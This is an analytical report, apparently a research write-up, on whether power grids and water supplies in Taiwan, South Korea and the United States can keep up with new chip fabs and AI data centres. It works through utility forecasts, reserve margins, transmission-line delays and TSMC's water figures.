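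S&P Global Ratings earlier projected that TSMC alone would use 23.7% of Taiwan's electricity by 2030. Taipower now expects almost the same share for the entire chip industry, including memory makers and other contract chipmakers. To reach 23.7%, TSMC would need about 80 billion kWh in Taiwan, three times what it used there in 2025. That would require growth of 25% a year, while its worldwide use grew by 13% in 2025. TSMC now uses roughly half of the industry's electricity. If it still does in 2030, Taipower's forecast implies a share of 12 or 13% for TSMC, so S&P's figure is probably about double what it should be.

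Taipower's forecast could also be too high. Electricity demand grew by only 1.2% a year over the past decade, and it fell by 0.3% in 2025 although the economy grew by 8.76%, according to Eco-Business' *Taiwan raises power demand forecast on AI, chip industry growth*. Officials attributed the fall to tariffs, which hurt steel and petrochemical makers, and to typhoons, which kept the summer cooler. They expect demand to pick up as chipmakers and data centre operators go ahead with delayed expansions.

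The government has therefore raised its forecast for growth in electricity demand from 1.7% a year to 2.5%. After ten years, the faster growth would add about 29 billion kWh to annual demand, as much as TSMC now uses worldwide in a year. In early 2026, Taipower estimated that the chip and AI industries would need more than 5 gigawatts (GW) of extra power by 2030. If they drew 5 GW around the clock, they would use 44 billion kWh a year. That is slightly more than the growth the government forecasts in Taiwan's total annual demand from 2025 to 2030, about 40 billion kWh.

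Much of the new demand will come from the Southern Taiwan Science Park, home to some of TSMC's most advanced fabs. Taipower forecasts that the park will draw about 4 GW in 2031 and use 9% of Taiwan's electricity (Liu, 2026, *Taiwan's power density tops Japan, South Korea*). If Taiwan's electricity use grows 2.5% a year, that 9% would be about 31 billion kWh, more than all of TSMC's Taiwan sites used in 2025. This is an average of 3.6 GW, so the park would run close to its peak day and night.

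### Will there be enough power stations?

The government plans to add 25 gas-fired units with a combined capacity of 26 GW by 2035. The Ministry of Economic Affairs expects this to keep supply adequate for at least the next decade (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan plans 25 gas-fired units to secure power for 10 years*).

The plan looks sufficient to meet Taiwan's electricity demand over a whole year. If the 26 GW of new units ran at full power only half the time, they would generate 114 billion kWh a year (26 GW × 4,380 hours). Annual demand should grow by about 84 billion kWh between 2025 and 2035. But TrendForce points out that the 26 GW is not a net increase, because old plants will close or run less. The ministry also hasn't chosen sites for 4.2 GW of the new capacity, due between 2033 and 2035.

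Taiwan has built a lot of solar power, so its power stations are now under the most strain in the evening, when solar output disappears and fabs draw as much as they did at noon. The ministry forecasts that the night-time reserve margin will fall to 7.1%, or about 3 GW, in 2029, according to Eco-Business. New units are due to start opening in 2030 and to lift the margin above 20% from 2031.

A 3 GW margin leaves little room for error. If 3 GW is 7.1% of night-time peak demand, that demand is about 42 GW. The new gas units average just over 1 GW each (26 ÷ 25), so the margin would fall to about 4.6% if one of the units due before 2029 were late, and to about 2.2% if two were. A heatwave or a breakdown at a large plant could then force Taipower to ask big users to cut back. The ministry plans to keep some worn-out plants as backup, which would reduce this risk.

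The ministry told legislators that Taiwan's electricity reserves never fell below 6% in 2025 and were above 10% on all but 23 days (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan says 2025 power supply stayed ample as demand eased*). These figures are reassuring, but demand fell that year. If it had grown by the 2.5% that the ministry now expects, the same power stations would have had less to spare.

Taipower is already adding capacity. It planned to start operating four gas units at its Hsinta and Taichung plants in 2026, and said it would at some point have 5.2 GW in trial operation at once, more than ever before.

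### What if the gas stops arriving?

Taiwan imports 97% of its energy. The broadcaster SETN's *封鎖啟示錄* puts gas at 50.6% of electricity generation, coal at 31.2% and renewables at about 15.4%. It also reports that in February 2026 Taiwan had only 11 days of gas in storage. If Taiwan burned more gas in new power stations without adding storage, its reserves would last fewer days.

The war in the Middle East tested this weakness in 2026 when it closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for gas from Qatar. In June, the state-owned gas importer CPC hoped that Qatari cargoes could start arriving in early September if the strait reopened (Liu, 2026, *Qatari LNG could reach Taiwan by September*). In July, the conflict spread to the Red Sea and the ministry brought forward its winter planning, although domestic supply was still stable (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan accelerates winter energy preparations as Middle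 East conflict raises supply risk*).

Taiwan therefore got through at least the first months of the disruption by paying more for gas. By the end of August, Taipower's gas had cost over NT$70 billion ($2.15 billion) more than it would have at prewar prices, according to *Taiwan industry seeks nuclear restart and utility relief amid energy costs boom* (Liu, 2026).

This is good evidence that Taiwan can replace one supplier when others are willing to sell. It is much weaker evidence about a blockade of Taiwan itself, which would stop gas from every country at once. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, warned in July that an interruption of Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy. The ministry rejected the warning and said the chip supply chain was resilient, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). Taiwan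 gets half of its electricity from gas and has 11 days of gas in reserve, so it would have to ration power within weeks of a complete blockade, even if it burned more coal. Fabs would be hard to protect, because pausing and restarting them is expensive.

### Could nuclear power return in time?

Taiwan closed its last nuclear reactor, at the Maanshan plant, in May 2025. The Democratic Progressive Party had come to power in 2016 promising to end nuclear power, and it let the island's six reactors close as their 40-year licences expired. Days before the last one shut, the opposition-controlled legislature changed the law to allow reactors to run for 60 years.

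Taipower applied in March 2026 to restart Maanshan's two reactors. The regulator finished reviewing the plan in September, but Taipower still has to complete safety inspections and submit another report. The economy minister has said the plant could reopen as soon as 2028, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026).

On 28 November, about 62% of voters in a referendum supported using nuclear power and ending the "nuclear-free homeland" policy. The result does not repeal the phase-out or authorise a restart, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). The cabinet said it respected the result and would speed up renewable energy. In 2018, voters struck the phase-out deadline from the law, but two months later the economy minister still ruled out any extensions or restarts.

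Maanshan could generate about 15 billion kWh a year, according to Eco-Business. That is 5% of Taiwan's consumption, or a quarter of the growth in electricity demand that Taipower expects from the chip industry by 2035. The plant's average output would be 1.7 GW (15 billion kWh ÷ 8,760 hours), enough to raise the night-time margin in 2029 from 7.1% to about 11%. A restart in 2028 would therefore help much more than one in 2032, when the gas units would already have relieved the shortage. The later restart would still save gas, and a reactor can run for more than a year on the fuel inside it. The ministry left nuclear power out of its supply plan because the restart has no fixed date, so any output from Maanshan would add to the planned supply.

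### Can the power reach the fabs?

TrendForce warns that projects may be delayed or have to be built elsewhere if a science park or city lacks substation capacity, even when there is enough power nationwide. Power stations and transmission lines often take longer to build than fabs, partly because of disputes over land.

Taipower needs about two years to build a dedicated 161-kilovolt line for a data centre, according to *AI data center boom in Taiwan faces power, high-voltage line hurdles* (Liu, 2026). If a line for a fab takes equally long, it could be ready in time, since TSMC needs two to three years to build the fab. But Taipower would have to start early, and the substation at the other end would need enough spare capacity. Taipower has to expand much more of the network for a park that draws 4 GW.

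Taipower wants more say in where chip plants and AI computing centres are built. It argues that they should go first to cities that support the construction of power plants. In October, its chairman, Tseng Wen-sheng, called for the power industry to take part in the technology sector's decisions as soon as possible, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taipower head wants power sector at the table in tech decisions* (2026). These requests suggest that Taipower expects trouble matching its network to its customers' plans, although it would also benefit from fewer local objections to its power plants.

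Data centres compete for some of the same grid connections as chip factories, especially in the crowded north, but the amounts are fairly small so far. TrendForce reports 1.1 to 1.2 GW of applications from AI data centres through 2035, and the ministry has set aside room for another 2 to 3 GW. Taipower expects chipmakers to use 110 billion kWh in 2035, an average of 12.6 GW, which is far more than data centres in Taiwan will use.

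### Is there enough clean power?

Taiwan cannot supply enough renewable electricity for TSMC to keep expanding and still meet its targets. The company wants renewable sources to supply 60% of its worldwide electricity by 2030. They supplied 20.1% in 2025, and the target for 2026 is 35%. If TSMC's electricity use grows by 13% again this year, it will need 11.4 billion kWh of renewable electricity to reach 35%, nearly twice the 5.8 billion it used in 2025. Its use of renewable electricity rose by only 2.2 billion kWh from 2024 to 2025.

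In Eco-Business' *TSMC’s renewable energy gap is putting Taiwan’s AI chip advantage at risk*, Chia-Wei Chao of the Taiwan Climate Action Network, a coalition of environmental groups, expects TSMC to use more than 42 billion kWh in 2030. Getting 60% of that from renewables would take over 25 billion kWh. Chao estimates that the 7.3 GW of renewable capacity TSMC has under contract will produce 14 billion, leaving a gap of 11 billion. TSMC's own estimate is 15.8 billion, which would supply 38% of its electricity and leave a gap of about 9 billion. The gap could be about 3 billion smaller if the contracts don't include the renewable electricity that TSMC's overseas sites already buy.

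Chao's forecast is modest, implying that TSMC's electricity demand will grow about 8% a year. If demand kept growing at 13%, TSMC would use 53 billion kWh in 2030 and need 32 billion of that from renewables. On the other hand, he suggests that renewables may supply only about 6.2% of the electricity at TSMC's main Taiwan fabs, while TSMC reports 11.4% for its Taiwan operations.

TSMC can't easily buy the renewable electricity it needs, because Taiwan doesn't produce much. Renewables supply 15.4% of the island's generation, or roughly 46 billion kWh a year. Under Chao's forecast, TSMC would need about half that amount in Taiwan to reach 60% renewable electricity, after subtracting what its overseas sites use now. The government aims to have 31.2 GW of solar and 10.97 GW of offshore wind by 2030. But several wind developers have cancelled contracts or fallen behind schedule, and officials now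 set their goals in gigawatts installed instead of as a percentage of generation.

Yu concludes that Taiwan can generate enough electricity for its growing chip industry, but not from green sources. A shortage of clean power would reduce chip production only if customers took their orders elsewhere. Some have a reason to, such as AMD, which wants its suppliers to cut their carbon intensity by 25% between 2024 and 2030. Chao cites an analysis in which a 2 nm wafer from TSMC in Taiwan causes 47% more emissions than a comparable Intel product from Oregon, mainly because Oregon's electricity is cleaner. The analysis assumes that both companies achieve a 90% yield.

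For now, customers have little power to make TSMC reduce the carbon footprint of its chips. TSMC has more orders than it can fill, and a customer that refused the chips on those grounds would probably lose its place to a competitor. Customers could have more influence if Intel or Samsung had spare capacity on equally good processes.

### Who pays for the electricity?

Taiwan's government has kept electricity prices steady while the cost of generation has risen, so Taipower and taxpayers have covered much of the difference. In March 2026, a review committee froze the average price at NT$3.78 per kWh. In September, the ministry postponed its next decision and kept the current price until the end of the year. It planned to first ask for NT$71.1 billion ($2.24 billion) of public money for Taipower, according to *Taiwan delays 2026 power rate decision as war drives fuel costs higher* (Liu, 2026).

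Taipower had already accumulated losses of NT$367 billion by the end of May, and its debts equalled 91.6% of its assets. The government has also proposed a supplementary budget of NT$607.6 billion, nearly 70% of it for energy subsidies and investment, according to Eco-Business' *Taiwan proposes record supplementary budget*. With finances this weak, Taipower can keep building only with state support, so the freeze could eventually delay the lines and power stations that chipmakers need.

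Electricity prices are unlikely to limit TSMC's expansion, because the company could afford to pay more. Its efficiency measures in 2025 saved 900 million kWh and NT$3.85 billion, which implies a price of about NT$4.28 per kWh. At that price, its Taiwan sites spent roughly NT$110 billion ($3.5 billion) on electricity. A 10% increase would cost $350 million, about 0.6% of what TSMC plans to invest this year. TrendForce reports that Fitch Ratings came to a similar view in July, saying that chipmakers could absorb a 10% rise fairly easily, while losses at petrochemical and textile companies would grow.

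It is harder to say whether other users subsidise TSMC. The NT$71.1 billion is NT$0.23 for each kWh Taiwan uses in a year. If every user benefited equally per kWh, TSMC's share would be about NT$6 billion. But the ministry said in September 2025, before the war, that industrial prices already broadly reflected costs. The larger question is who should pay for the new substations, lines and backup plants that Taipower builds mainly for a few big users. TrendForce argues that spreading this cost evenly over all customers hides how much those users add to it.

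The government's answer so far is to make large users supply some of their own power. In July, legislators discussed a rule that would have required users with contracts of at least 5 megawatts (MW) to install both generators and storage. The ministry counted more than 700 such companies and suggested a transition of about five years. The Chinese National Federation of Industries put the number at over 400 and asked the legislature to apply the rule only to new or expanded sites and to offer alternatives, according to the Central News Agency's *立院審查能源管理法* (2026).

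The law that passed on 21 August gave industry much of what it wanted. It covers only new or expanded sites above a certain size, according to 鉅亨網's *AI吃電大戶皮繃緊了！能管法三讀通過 新設AIDC要自備電力或儲能* (2026). Companies can choose between generation and storage. In mid-September, the ministry had yet to set the size threshold, the amount of equipment required or the deadline, according to the Central News Agency's *《能源管理法》修正案三讀通過* (2026). The 5 MW figure is therefore only a proposal.

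Any new TSMC fab would almost certainly exceed the threshold, since a large fab draws 100 MW or more. Batteries would help most in the evening, because a fab could charge them at midday and draw less from the grid after sunset, but they wouldn't add any energy over the year. A fab with its own gas turbines would put less load on the public grid, but it would depend on the same imported gas. Lee Tsung-che of PwC's green technology business in Taiwan expects the added cost to influence where companies build. He also warns that facility teams at most manufacturers may lack experience running large generators.

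### Has a lack of power held up any fab?

There is no clear case of a power shortage delaying a chip factory in Taiwan. TrendForce warns of possible delays but doesn't name a fab that has suffered one. The ministry refers to expansions that chipmakers had delayed, but other factors, such as tariffs or weak demand for older chips, could explain those delays. TSMC reports uninterrupted production in 2025. A power-related delay could still have gone unreported, because neither TSMC nor Taipower has much reason to publicise one, and a company may choose another site long before it announces a project.

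The critics worry mostly about the future, and they disagree about what to do. The opposition parties that called the referendum argue that chipmaking and AI need nuclear power to keep electricity stable and affordable. Tzu-Hsien Tung, chairman of the electronics manufacturer Pegatron, wants Taiwan to build ten reactors in ten years. Chao also opposes relying more on gas, but he wants Taiwan to generate more renewable power.

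The government's case is stronger than its critics' on capacity after 2030, because its plan leaves a margin of more than 20% without any nuclear power. Even if a quarter of the new gas units were late, Taiwan might still have enough power by keeping old plants open. The government's case is weaker for 2028 to 2030, when a delay of one or two units could use up most of the night-time reserve. The critics' strongest argument is about Taiwan's reliance on imported fuel. The 26 GW of new plants would let TSMC expand in normal times, but would make more of its production depend on imported gas, and Taiwan can store only 11 days' supply.

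## Do chip factories in other countries run short of power?

There is no documented case in South Korea or the United States of a finished fab standing idle for lack of electricity. South Korea faces the greater risk, because companies plan to build fabs in an area that generates very little electricity, and those fabs could need over a fifth of what the whole country now generates. American fab projects are much smaller and have had more trouble with workers and permits than with power. But companies are requesting far more electricity for data centres than for fabs, sometimes from the same utilities.

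### South Korea's cluster at Yongin

Samsung and SK hynix make most of the world's HBM, which takes more energy to make than any other part of an accelerator. They are building their next large group of fabs at Yongin, south of Seoul. Samsung's site needs 9 GW for six fabs, and SK hynix's needs 6 GW. According to a parliamentary research report described by Digital Today, the two sites together would draw about a quarter as much power as the whole Seoul area, but local supply is about 1.9 GW.

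The 15 GW is probably an upper limit on what the cluster will draw. If it drew that much continuously, it would use 131 billion kWh a year, 4.6 times as much as TSMC used worldwide in 2025. At 1,000 kWh per memory wafer, the middle estimate used earlier for the H100, that would be enough for 131 million wafers a year, about eight times TSMC's total capacity in 2024. The companies may have requested extra power for future growth, and the total includes some of their suppliers. If the fabs draw half as much, some of the planned power lines could be years late without delaying production. KEPCO, the state utility, still has to plan for what its customers have requested.

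SK hynix's Yongin cluster received its first power in July 2026, through a line from a nearby substation (Kim, 2026, *KEPCO, SamsungElectronics, and SK Hanik Form ‘One Team’ Partnership*). The supply runs through a tunnel designed to carry 2.83 GW. The Asia Business Daily's *Power Duct Penetration for Power Supply to Yongin Wonsam Semiconductor Cluster* gave August 2026 as the completion date, two years and four months after work began, so the project finished on time.

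If SK hynix's four planned fabs share the 6 GW equally, each needs 1.5 GW, so this supply of 2.83 GW is enough for almost two of them. More lines should follow in 2031 and 2032. SK hynix has brought the fourth fab forward by 12 years to 2033, according to Tom's Hardware's *South Korea's $880 billion chip and AI plan*, so it is due only about a year after the last line. A third fab that opened before 2031 could also run short.

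Samsung's site depends on power stations that don't exist yet. In August 2026, the government, KEPCO and the two chipmakers agreed on three 1 GW gas plants inside the complex. These plants and short power lines nearby should meet the first fabs' needs by 2032. KEPCO would then upgrade existing lines by 2035 and later build new ones from the east coast and central Korea, so that all six fabs have power by 2041.

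The gas plants don't need long power lines, but turbines are scarce. Jacob Tetlow, chief operating officer of the Arizona utility APS, told AZ Big Media that a turbine takes about four years to arrive and the plant another two years to build. At that pace, a plant ordered when the companies signed the August agreement would open in August 2032, with a few months to spare. Gas is also contentious. A committee of the ruling Democratic Party demanded that the government cancel an earlier plan for six gas plants growing to about 10 GW.

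### Why the power lines take so long

South Korea generates most of its electricity on the coasts, so KEPCO plans 1,153 km of high-voltage lines to bring it to Yongin. The lines would cost 37 trillion won (about $24 billion), and KEPCO hopes to finish them by 2036. KEPCO has a poor record with long lines. One line, from Bukdangjin to Sintangjeong, took 22 years, including more than ten to choose the route. The delays cost KEPCO 1.17 trillion won ($810 million).

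Local opposition has already slowed the most important new line, which would carry about 8 GW from the east coast on 436 towers over 280 km. In 2024, the city of Hanam, where the line ends, put the whole line in doubt by refusing to let KEPCO expand a substation. Another line, from Sinwonju to Yongin, will cross seven cities and counties on about 130 towers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Electric Power Corporation to Promote Construction of 345kV Sinwonju~Dongyongin Transmission Line*. KEPCO aims to complete it in 2032, but any of the seven local governments could object.

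The government has responded to opponents of pylons by moving some cables underground. The Asia Business Daily reported in January 2026 that KEPCO will lay cables beneath a new road at Yongin while another agency builds the road, the first such project in the country. Underground cables work well over short distances, as SK hynix's tunnel also shows, but burying hundreds of kilometres of line from the coast would be much more expensive.

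Reports differ on how much of its 6 GW SK hynix has secured. A January report put it at only 3 GW, but in October 황 reported that the company had agreements for all 6 GW, signed in 2021 and 2024. Both agreements predate the January report, so the two figures must rest on different definitions of "secured". Samsung has agreements for 6 of its 9 GW, and KEPCO hopes to sign the last agreement in 2027. SK hynix first received power about five years after its first agreement, and construction took less than half of that time.

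KEPCO's debts could slow the work further, because it has to build one of the largest networks in its history while borrowing less. It has to reduce its bonds from five times its capital to twice by the end of 2027, according to 황 (2026), in *한전 사장 "호남 반도체 클러스터 전력망 비용 20% 미만 부담"*. This is why it asked Samsung and SK hynix to prepay 25 trillion won for electricity, but they refused.

### Moving the fabs closer to the power

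In early 2026, the Democratic Party's branch in North Jeolla, a southwestern province, set up a committee to bring Samsung's Yongin fabs there. Supporters argued that the power lines around Seoul had no spare capacity. The government kept the Yongin site, but in June it announced a second cluster in Honam, a southwestern region with a lot of renewable power. Samsung and SK hynix would each build two memory fabs on the site of a military airport in Gwangju. The four fabs would cost about 800 trillion won and need 6.3 GW of power.

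Honam should get power sooner than Samsung's site at Yongin. KEPCO plans to supply 3 GW by 2029 through a new substation and a short branch from an existing line. It hopes to sign an agreement by the end of 2026 for another 3 GW. It will look first at land along national roads and rivers to avoid disputes over the route.

Honam's connection is also cheaper. Connecting the first 3 GW will cost 1.4 trillion won, or about 0.5 trillion per gigawatt. The long lines to Yongin would cost about 2.5 trillion won per gigawatt for the cluster's 15 GW. The comparison is rough because Yongin will also have its own gas plants and Honam's later connections may cost more. Samsung and SK hynix are due to pay over 80% of the 1.4 trillion won, unless the state steps in under a new semiconductor law. The full 1.4 trillion won is less than 0.2% of the cost of the fabs.

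The 2029 date is still ambitious because it allows about three years from agreement to power, compared with five for SK hynix at Yongin. 김 (2026) reported in July, in *서남권 800조 반도체 5년내 조성?*, that the plans for Honam's power and water still gave only a general direction, and that this planning had taken at least two years for Yongin. If Honam also needed two years for planning, and then the two years and four months that SK hynix's supply took to build, power would arrive in late 2030.

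The government is taking shortcuts to avoid this. It has moved to exempt the first line from the usual feasibility study, according to *호남 반도체산단 전격전* (김승환, 2026). *호남 반도체 앞당기려 부산 변전소 변압기 '빼 쓰기'* (탁, 2026) reports that the government is also diverting transformers meant for substations in Busan and elsewhere, which could delay those substations. If so, Honam's fabs may get their power on time because other customers wait longer.

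Chip factories also need enough power generation, as well as a grid connection. *Presidential official refutes electricity supply concerns over Honam chip cluster plan* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that a senior official rejected doubts about the region's supply. Critics point out that fabs need power all night, when solar panels produce none. Jeong Yong-hoon, a nuclear engineer at the research university KAIST, estimated that the two chip clusters and planned AI data centres would need 39.7 GW, or 348 billion kWh a year. That is 58% of all the electricity South Korea generated in 2025, according to *반도체·AI에 발전량 58% 더 필요* (박, 2026).

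Jeong presented this estimate at an event hosted by an opposition lawmaker. It assumes that every project is built and runs at full power all year (39.7 GW × 8,760 hours). If he used the loads given above for the two clusters, data centres account for about 18 GW of the total, almost as much as the fabs. Actual use will almost certainly be lower than the estimate, but even half of it would be 29% of the country's 2025 generation, and Jeong expects nuclear plants started now to open only between 2032 and 2035. South Korea could therefore be short of generation nationally as well as short of power lines.

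### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC is working on six fabs in Phoenix, where APS, Arizona's biggest utility, supplies the power. The best estimate of their consumption, in NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for TSMC Arizona* (2024), is based on observations at the Taiwanese fab that TSMC is copying. Each of the first three fabs would use 2.85 million kWh a day at full production, an average of 119 MW per fab, or 356 MW for all three.

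APS gave a higher figure, about 200 MW for the first phase, according to the Arizona Technology Council. The gap is too large to be the difference between average and peak use, because TSMC's price plan, first used for data centres, requires a customer's average load to be at least 92% of its peak. A fab averaging 119 MW could therefore peak at no more than about 129 MW. The rest of the 200 MW may be room for growth.

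APS has kept up with construction so far. It already had lines across the site when TSMC bought it, and TSMC chose Phoenix partly for its reliable power. To serve the expansion, APS has bought nearly 55 acres near the fabs for $25 million and plans to build a substation with underground lines there, according to Construction Reporter's *Arizona Public Service Preparing to Build Huge Substation*. APS also agreed to install diesel generators as emergency backup for the second fab.

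In 2023, TSMC postponed production at the first fab from 2024 to 2025. It blamed a shortage of skilled workers, not a lack of power. The second fab is ahead of its 2024 schedule. TSMC then expected volume production to start in 2028, but the City of Phoenix now says 2027 and reports that the building is complete.

The later fabs will face more competition for electricity. In June 2026, APS was running about 8.3 GW and had requests for nearly 17 GW more, according to Axios (2026). Six fabs at 119 MW each would draw 712 MW, less than a twentieth of those requests. Kevin Thompson, one of the state's utility regulators, said a grid that took over 100 years to build would have to double in four to five years.

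Tetlow said that APS's queue, which he put at 19 GW, is for data centres and not for ordinary industrial customers. He also called the number somewhat misleading, because many developers ask for power in several parts of the country but will build in only one. A fab can therefore get a connection without waiting behind every speculative data centre. However, APS needs turbines and power stations to serve both fabs and data centres, and TSMC announced in July 2026 that it intends to build several more fabs in Arizona.

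### Micron in New York

Micron, the largest American memory maker, plans four fabs at Clay, near Syracuse. It asked for up to 480 MW for the first two and about the same for the other two, according to the local news report *Energy leaders warn*. The total of about 960 MW is nearly three times the average load of TSMC's first three Arizona fabs, although Micron's figure is a maximum, not an average.

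The connection itself is simple because the site is close to a large substation. The utility National Grid is building eight underground lines, two for each fab, and the longest is about two miles (National Grid's *About the Project* describes the route). ENR's *New York Greenlights Power Link for Micron's $100B Megafab* reports that state regulators approved the lines in October 2025. National Grid gave notice in February 2026 that construction was starting.

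Micron had wanted to connect to the grid as early as 2025. It missed that date, but it had not yet built a fab that needed the power. The project's federal environmental review was open for public comment until August 2025, so the fabs and the lines were waiting for permits at about the same time. Micron told investors in December 2025 that the first fab would supply chips from 2030. National Grid therefore has about four years to build two miles of line, while KEPCO has six years to finish a route across much of South Korea.

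Power generation could be a bigger problem than the lines. The operator of New York's grid warned that big new users such as Micron, electric heating and electric cars would add to demand while the state closes its fossil fuel plants. The fabs will open gradually, though. ConstructConnect reports that work on the campus will continue until 2041, which gives the state more time to add power stations and lets Micron slow down if the state doesn't add them.

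### A fab with its own power station

Elon Musk's companies plan to run their proposed chip factory in Grimes County, Texas, without the grid. The factory, called Terafab, would make and package chips and is planned in up to four phases. SpaceX's agreement with the county says the operations "are not expected to use electricity from the grid", according to Facilities Dive. The company plans a gas-fired power station of roughly a gigawatt or more. Riley Trettel, who runs energy development at SpaceX, said at a public meeting that the factory would have its own gas plants and very large batteries, TechSpot reports.

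SpaceX wants the first phase running before the end of 2027, too soon for a turbine that takes four years to arrive. Musk may be able to avoid that wait because he bought APR Energy, which rents out mobile turbines and says it can install them within 30 to 60 days. The site also once had a coal power station, so some of the heavy equipment may be reusable.

Owning the power station makes SpaceX responsible for keeping it running. If a turbine fails, the batteries must respond within milliseconds and another turbine must take over, or the fab could lose the wafers in its tools. The agreement doesn't rule out a grid connection, so Terafab may have one as backup. A good reason to choose gas over solar is that gas can supply power all night. Some commentators argue instead that solar panels need inverters, which can distort the current, but this is a weak argument because batteries need inverters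 too.

Even if it doesn't use the grid, Terafab will compete with data centres. Data centres in Texas now have permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas power, according to *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026). Before that, officials had approved no such permits for two months, and the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned on pausing permits for data centres again. A chip factory might escape such a pause, but it would still need the same engines, turbines and gas pipelines.

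Power is unlikely to be the first thing that delays Terafab. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, argues that SpaceX can't build a 2 nm fab without a proven manufacturing process, which he says it doesn't have, although Intel has joined the project. Power doesn't seem to have decided the location either. SpaceX's *Project Description* lists power among the things the company compared in four states, but calls property tax the largest difference in recurring cost. The document is part of an application for a tax break, so SpaceX had an obvious reason to say this.

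### How the projects compare

| Project | Load (MW) | Power source | Connection date | Delay and its cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK hynix, Yongin | 6,000 | Nearby substation, then lines from the east coast | 2,830 MW in July 2026; more in 2031 and 2032 | None so far; local opposition could delay later lines |
| Samsung, Yongin | 9,000 | Three gas plants and nearby lines, then long lines | First stage by 2032; all by 2041 | Disputes over land compensation and power lines |
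| Samsung and SK hynix, Honam | 6,300 | Branches from existing lines | 3,000 MW by 2029 | None yet; transformers are scarce |
| TSMC, Arizona (first three fabs) | 356 on average | APS grid | First fab connected | First fab a year late because of labour; second a year early |
| Micron, New York | 960 | Grid, through a substation up to two miles away | Requested for 2025; lines under construction since 2026 | Permits |
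| Terafab, Texas (first phase) | Not published; about 1,000 or more on site | Gas plants and batteries | End of 2027 | None yet; manufacturing process is the main doubt |

The Korean loads are the maximum power requested for much larger fabs, so they are not directly comparable with TSMC's average loads. At 1.5 GW, one fab at Yongin would have about 12 times the load of one in Arizona. Neither subsidies nor weak demand caused any of the delays in the table, although TSMC's plans for its third Arizona fab allowed for changes in subsidies and demand.

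Distance explains much of the difference in speed. KEPCO and National Grid can connect a fab within a few years if a strong substation is nearby, because the lines are short enough to bury and cross few people's land. Bringing power across a country takes much longer. A company that builds near a strong substation can therefore avoid much of the risk of a late connection, although it can't be sure that the power stations supplying the substation will have enough power to spare.

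### Does moving production abroad help?

Moving chip production abroad eases demand on the home country's power supply, but only slightly and after several years. TSMC's first three Arizona fabs would use 3.1 billion kWh a year (8.54 million kWh × 365), equal to 12% of what TSMC used in Taiwan in 2025. That is about a tenth of the growth in electricity use that Taipower expects from Taiwan's chip industry between 2026 and 2030.

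The effect would be larger on the evenings when Taiwan's power supply is tightest. If the same three fabs were running in Taiwan in 2029, they would cut the island's night-time reserve margin from 7.1% to about 6.2%. Building them in Arizona avoids that drop, but if a single power station in Taiwan opened late, the margin would fall by more than twice as much.

The Arizona fabs slow the growth of TSMC's power demand in Taiwan but don't reverse it, because TSMC is still expanding there. The City of Phoenix expects about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below to be in Arizona once the announced fabs are complete. Most of the rest will presumably need power in Taiwan. TSMC also can't move production quickly if a shortage develops. It broke ground on the first Arizona fab in April 2021 and took about four years to reach volume production, long enough for Taipower to build a dedicated line.

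Moving fabs to another country also moves their demand for power. In Arizona, they join a grid where data centre operators want twice as much power as APS now supplies. Moving is still worthwhile if the new location can add power stations faster, or if the old one is short of imported fuel. Spreading fabs across countries also means that a blackout or blockade in one of them stops a smaller share of the world's chip production, although accelerators with processors made in Arizona would still depend on South Korean memory.

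## Does water limit chip factories, and how much energy does securing it take?

Water shortages have occasionally disrupted chip production in Taiwan, but farmers have suffered far more. Securing enough water takes little energy. Desalinating all the tap water TSMC uses worldwide would take electricity equal to about 1.5 to 2.6% of the company's current consumption. The harder problems are how long desalination plants take to build and who goes without water until they are ready.

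### What fabs do with water

A fab rinses its wafers many times with ultrapure water, which contains almost no salt, organic matter, particles or dissolved gas. To make it, a fab typically filters tap water and passes it through activated carbon to remove organic matter. Pumps then force the water through a membrane that holds back most of the salt, a process called reverse osmosis. Ion-exchange resins capture nearly all the remaining salt, ultraviolet light breaks down the last organic compounds, and very fine filters remove particles.

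Fabs also use water in cooling towers, exhaust gas scrubbers and air-cleaning systems. These can run on less pure water, so a fab can reuse rinse water in them. TSMC sorts its used water into 39 streams according to what is in it.

Nearly all the electricity a fab uses ends up as heat, so its electricity use can give an estimate of the cooling towers' share of its water. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.68 kWh of heat. If evaporation removed all the heat from the 28.8 billion kWh that TSMC used in 2025, it would take about 42 million cubic metres of water, or 28% of the water TSMC took in. The actual share could be lower because some heat leaves in other ways, or higher because the towers also drain some water to stop salt from building up. The scrubbers' share is harder to estimate, partly because TSMC reuses their wastewater.

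### Withdrawn, consumed and recycled water

Published figures for water use often mix three quantities. Withdrawal is the water a fab takes in. Consumption is the part it doesn't return, mostly because it evaporates. Recycled flow counts water each time the fab cleans and reuses it, so it can be much larger than withdrawal.

| TSMC worldwide, 2025 | Million cubic metres |
|---|---|
| Tap water taken in | 127.1 |
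| Reclaimed water taken in | 22.7 |
| Wastewater discharged | 97.7 |
| Consumed (taken in minus discharged) | 52.1 |
| Recycled inside the fabs | 318.9 |

Reclaimed water comes from plants that treat used water, mostly household sewage. TSMC labels its tap water "consumption", although it later discharges most of its water. For 2024, TSMC reported 129 million cubic metres of water use in its annual report and 109 million of tap water in its sustainability report. Reclaimed water probably explains most of the gap.

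The company has said it aims to use each drop of water about 3.5 times (Barrett, 2021, *Taiwan's drought is exposing just how much water chipmakers like TSMC use*). It reached that level in 2025 if only tap water counts as intake ((127.1 + 318.9) ÷ 127.1). Counting reclaimed water as well lowers the figure to 3.1.

### How much water does a wafer take?

TSMC used 153.3 litres of tap water per mask layer in 2025, so a wafer with 80 layers took about 12.3 cubic metres (153.3 × 80). Adding reclaimed water raises this to about 14.5 cubic metres. imec's model gives a lower figure of no more than 10 cubic metres drawn per wafer for nodes from N28 to A14, judging by where the axis of Gallagher's chart ends.

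TSMC had aimed to use 2.7% less water per layer than in 2010, but it used 8.8% more. It blames new fabs, which need water while engineers are still testing the tools and few wafers are coming out. Seven new sites or phases, including those in Arizona and Japan, used about 20% of its tap water. TSMC says that without them it would have used 122.3 litres per layer, 13.2% less than the 140.9 litres it used in 2010.

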